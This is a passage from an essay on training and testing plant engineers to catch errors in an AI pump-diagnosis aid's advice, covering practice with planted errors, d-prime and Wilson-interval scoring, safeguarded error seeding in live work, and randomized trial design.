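The list of decisions comes first because engineers may need opposite habits for different kinds of advice. Suppose, as before, that a seized pump costs $40,000 and a needless shutdown costs $5,000. An engineer who can't check the advice should override a recommendation to keep the pump running if it is more than about 11% likely to be wrong. When the aid recommends an immediate shutdown, wrongly overriding it is the more expensive mistake, so the engineer should shut the pump down unless the advice is more than about 89% likely to be wrong. A course that taught engineers to be equally sceptical of both recommendations would be dangerous.

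The plant needs the supplier's help with the error record. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *General staff training and product-specific user training for digital healthcare technologies*, guidance for British health organisations, lists what a developer should provide, including the tool's intended purpose, its possible biases and errors, and its performance on different groups of patients. A pump-aid supplier could provide similar figures by pump model and operating condition. The plant should ask for them before it signs the contract.

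Based on this plant's record, the trainer would teach the two useful patterns identified earlier, newly restarted pumps and loose sensors. The course should also include one kind of fault that the aid diagnoses better than the engineers do, so that they learn when to accept its advice as well as when to doubt it.

### Running the course

On the first morning, engineers diagnose 12 past faults from the raw readings and then learn the true causes. This gives them a rough idea of how their own accuracy compares with the aid's. The Berlin researchers gave all their students this kind of practice, so their experiments can't show how much it helped.

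Engineers then practise with the aid, which is wrong on eight of the first 40 cases. Five of the errors are false diagnoses and three are missed faults. The programme includes both kinds because practice with one did not protect the Berlin students from the other. Two of the eight errors fit none of the taught patterns, so that engineers don't assume the list is complete. Some of the 32 correct recommendations look odd. After each case, the trainer reveals the true fault and the reading that pointed to it. The last 20 cases contain at most one error, and the trainer tells engineers how rarely the aid is wrong at work.

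The four rehearsals cover what happens after an engineer disagrees with the aid. In the first, the aid recommends keeping a pump running, but a hand-held meter shows dangerous vibration, so the engineer stops the pump and tells the control room. In the second, the shift supervisor objects. In the third, the person who must approve the shutdown doesn't answer the phone. In the fourth, a check shows that the aid was right, and the engineer has to drop the objection.

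This part of the course needs precise instructions. In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, Zeltser argues from experience in computer security that employers should teach people when to escalate instead of telling them to be careful. For example, employees should contact the security team if a tool suggests bypassing a normal process. A plant could write an equally specific rule, such as "Call the reliability engineer if the aid and the hand-held meter disagree about a pump that feeds the boiler."

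Engineers also practise recording their decisions. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* describes a system, suggested by interviewees, that stores the clinician's first opinion, the AI's output and the final decision. The interviewees wanted the recording to be as automatic as possible.

If engineers have to justify only their overrides, accepting becomes the easier choice. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), one group of students had to give a short reason each time they accepted or rejected an AI writing suggestion. That would take too long for thousands of pump diagnoses, but the software could ask for a reason after every override and after one acceptance in 20, chosen at random.

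### Refreshing the training

Nobody knows the right interval between refreshers. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures*, a paper on medical training, reports that some studies found skills intact after 14 months, while others found a decline after six. Three months is a cautious starting point, and the plant can lengthen the interval if engineers' scores hold steady. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared three kinds of refresher for a simulated process-control task: practising it again, taking a test on it and rehearsing it mentally. The plant's retest could therefore also serve as a refresher.

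Engineers need a training session for every update to the tool, even if their last session was recent. The players studied by Bansal and colleagues had to discover an update's new errors during the game. A session before the release would let engineers make their early mistakes on past cases.

### How existing programmes compare

England's National Health Service (NHS) has detailed public guidance on training people to use AI. Health Education England's *Foundational AI education for all healthcare workers* proposes a general course to build awareness and familiarity, not skills. Health Education England's *Product-specific user training* covers individual tools and is much closer to the pump programme. Users should learn where the tool is likely to make errors, how to interpret any probability it gives, how to record a decision and what to do when the tool contradicts their judgement.

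Health Education England's *Developing Healthcare Workers' Confidence in AI* illustrates these duties with tri-X, a hypothetical tool that decides which X-rays staff should review first. Tri-X's users override it where it is prone to error, switch to a fall-back procedure if it fails, report suspected errors and keep their training up to date.

The main difference is in practice and testing. The product-specific requirements do not include practice with wrong recommendations. The AI and Digital Regulations Service suggests evaluating training by assessing users' knowledge and confidence with tools such as surveys and written feedback. Confidence is a poor measure of performance, because users can become more confident without making better decisions, as in the recruitment experiment described earlier.

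The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Establishing Healthcare Workers' Confidence in AI* describes Articulate Pro, an NHS project that introduced software to help pathologists read prostate biopsies at three sites. The training went further than a lecture by letting pathologists practise in a separate copy of the software. Trainees had their own practice environment, partly to avoid deskilling. The account does not report whether anyone got better at catching the software's errors.

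There is less evidence about employers' programmes. A December 2026 column in Business Standard reports that some organisations put managers through scenarios in which errors are deliberately planted in an AI's output. A loan officer might get a misleading risk recommendation, or a personnel manager a biased shortlist, and would have to find the problem, justify intervening and document the reasons. The column names no organisation that does this and cites no source for the claim, so it is weak evidence that the practice is common.

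Other accounts from 2026 describe proposals or plans. The Korea Times' *How AI should change job interviews* (2026) suggests giving job applicants a maintenance recommendation with a subtle but serious error. It also cites a Business Insider report from May that Google planned to let some applicants use its Gemini assistant in coding interviews and assess how well they checked its output. Google had not shown that this hiring test predicts job performance.

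In *Singapore's AI roll-out needs a 'disagreement drill'*, Tsipursky proposes a ten-minute exercise in which employees look for one mistake planted in a document, repeated a month later. The exercise would be cheap and could start a useful discussion. But finding a mistake is easier for employees who know there is one than for those who must first suspect it, and the exercise doesn't test whether they would accept a correct document.

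### Testing for both kinds of error

A test needs both correct and incorrect recommendations, with a separate score for each. An engineer who rejected every recommendation would get full marks on a test made up entirely of wrong advice, but at work would shut down pumps that the tool had correctly identified as healthy.

Suppose the test has 40 new cases, and the aid is wrong on 10 of them. Engineers have the same instruments, side tasks and time limits as at work, and get no feedback until the end. The table shows four possible results.

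| Engineer | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 | Undefined |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 | Undefined |
| Suspicious | 8 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 0.84 |
| Selective | 8 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 2.12 |

The last column is a standard measure of discrimination called d′ (pronounced "d prime"). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used it to study how 290 people judged texts with different kinds of AI help, after a training phase with feedback. Adapted to overrides, the formula is

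d′ = Z(share of wrong advice overridden) − Z(share of right advice overridden)

Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A d′ of zero means that the engineer overrides right and wrong advice equally often. The formula is undefined at 0% and 100%, but the first two engineers plainly don't distinguish right advice from wrong. The suspicious and selective engineers catch the same number of errors, but the suspicious one rejects five times as much good advice.

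Errors are far more common in this test than at work, so it probably overstates how many errors engineers would catch on the job. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that automation bias is more frequent when automation is highly accurate. But testing at the pump aid's real error rate of 1% would take 100 hours per engineer, because each would have to judge 1,000 cases, at six minutes each, to meet ten errors.

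The plant can use a second session to estimate how the whole group performs when errors are rarer. If each of the 40 engineers judges 50 recommendations, including one that is wrong, the group faces 40 errors at a rate of 2%. One error per engineer is too few to assess individuals, but the group's results can show whether people who did well on the first test stop checking when errors are rare.

Engineers may also behave differently when they know somebody is watching. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed AI recommendations less often when a personnel evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. A manager who watches the test might therefore see more overrides than usual, both good and bad.

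The retest should come months later and use new cases. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the effects of training people to respond better to false claims usually faded within weeks or months where researchers measured them. But lessons on judging claims about medical treatments still helped a year later.

### Why small tests mislead

An engineer who catches eight of ten seeded errors has a score of 80%, but a different set of ten could easily have produced a six or a nine. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true catch rates that fit such a score. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

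[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 10, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. The engineer might miss half of all such errors or hardly any. More errors narrow the range, but slowly:

| Errors caught | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 32 of 40 | 80% | 65% to 90% |
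| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

A pass mark of eight out of ten would therefore misjudge many people. An engineer who really catches 60% of errors has about a one-in-six chance of passing, and one who catches 90% has about a 7% chance of failing. A low score justifies offering more practice but is a poor reason to take someone off the job.

The intervals are also valid only if the test errors resemble those at work. If all ten involve restarted pumps, even a perfect score is little evidence that a graduate will catch errors involving loose sensors.

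### Seeding errors in live work

Employers can collect more evidence by seeding errors into ordinary work, where people don't know which cases are tests. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to some X-ray images of passengers' bags, then shows security officers whether they detected them. Under EU rules, officers whose detection rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

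The method depends on realistic tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 of these images from one European airport. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, often because the weapon lay where no attacker would hide it. The airport's officers had detected 88% of the projected threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones they would detect.

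A crime laboratory in Houston tests its staff in a similar way. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team submitted 973 invented cases, disguised as police evidence, between 2015 and 2018. Analysts had completed 901 by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily, and recognised only 51 as tests, some of them because the handwriting on the forms was too neat.

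Neither programme inserts wrong advice from a decision aid, so a plant would have to adapt the idea. Its main problem is that somebody might act on a seeded error. These safeguards would reduce the risk:

- Seed only advice that would cause unnecessary work, such as replacing a sound bearing. Test false all-clears in a simulator, because a software fault could otherwise leave a failing pump running.
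- Hold the work order until the software has revealed the seeded error, so that nobody opens the pump.
- Show the aid's real recommendation as soon as the engineer responds, or after ten minutes if the engineer doesn't.
- Give a supervisor outside the team a list of the seeded errors and the power to cancel them. Stop seeding during emergencies.
- Keep the seeded cases out of the maintenance history and out of any data the supplier uses to retrain the aid.

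The Houston laboratory took similar precautions. It kept its test fingerprints and DNA profiles out of national databases, and it told police officers when it had used their names. The testers also made mistakes. In one case, the quality team contaminated a sample that should have contained only cocaine, and an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in it. If an engineer disputes a seeded error, the plant should check its own answer before it marks the engineer wrong.

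Too many seeded errors would damage trust in a good aid. The Houston team aimed for test cases equal to 5% of completed work. Outside the two taught patterns, the pump aid is wrong about 0.5% of the time, so replacing 5% of its advice with errors would raise the error rate engineers see to about 5.5%. They would then have good reason to check everything, even though checking the unaltered advice loses the plant about $240 each time on average. Seeding one error in every 200 recommendations would raise the rate to only 1%, below the 1.2% at which checking starts to save money.

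At that rate, an engineer who gets ten recommendations a week would receive a seeded error about every 20 weeks. The 40 engineers together would receive about 100 a year, which is enough to track the team's performance but too few to rank individual engineers.

Engineers might also dismiss a real warning as a test. The Houston laboratory gave analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a test case and fined them a dollar for a wrong guess, which Hundl and colleagues say made analysts hyperaware of the programme. In a plant, engineers should treat every recommendation as real and report any suspicion that it was a test only after they have dealt with it. Managers should tell staff in advance that some recommendations will contain seeded errors, and that anyone who misses one will be given practice rather than punished.

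Peters (2026), of the consultancy RGP, recommends injecting failures to keep reviewers alert and scoring reviewers on what they catch instead of what they approve. Like a test made up only of wrong advice, that scoring rewards people for rejecting everything, so the score also needs to cover how they handle correct recommendations.

### Testing the programme itself

Good test scores can't show that the course worked unless there is an untrained group for comparison. The plant would therefore assign some engineers at random to take the course now and others to wait. Engineers on the same shift talk to each other and could pass on what they learned, so it would be safer to assign whole shifts or sites.

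*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) sets out a useful order for such a trial: a baseline test, randomly assigned practice, an immediate test and a delayed one. It suggests a first delay of 7 to 14 days and longer follow-up where people will use the skill repeatedly, because a test after one week can't show that an effect lasts for months. It notes that an earlier test can change the result of a later one. The plant could therefore retest a different random third of each group after one, three and six months. The waiting group would take the course only after the last retest.

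Both groups should work on real past cases with their usual tools and workload, and the people scoring them should not know who took the course. The main results would be the share of wrong advice and the share of right advice that each group overrides. The researchers should count everyone assigned to the course, including dropouts, because the engineers who finish may be the most careful.

The trial would need more engineers than one plant employs. If untrained engineers override 50% of wrong recommendations and trained engineers override 70%, a trial with ten wrong recommendations per engineer would need about 26 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the course also raises overrides of right recommendations from 10% to 15%, detecting that increase with 30 right recommendations per engineer would take about 156 engineers in each group. Both figures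 assume a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same engineer. Assigning whole shifts to each group, rather than individual engineers, would require more engineers.

The smaller change could matter more. Across 1,000 recommendations to keep a pump running, ten of them wrong, the course would lead engineers to catch two more errors, saving $80,000. But they would also shut down about 50 more healthy pumps, costing almost $250,000. A trial with 26 engineers in each group would probably detect the increase in errors caught but not the increase in unnecessary shutdowns.
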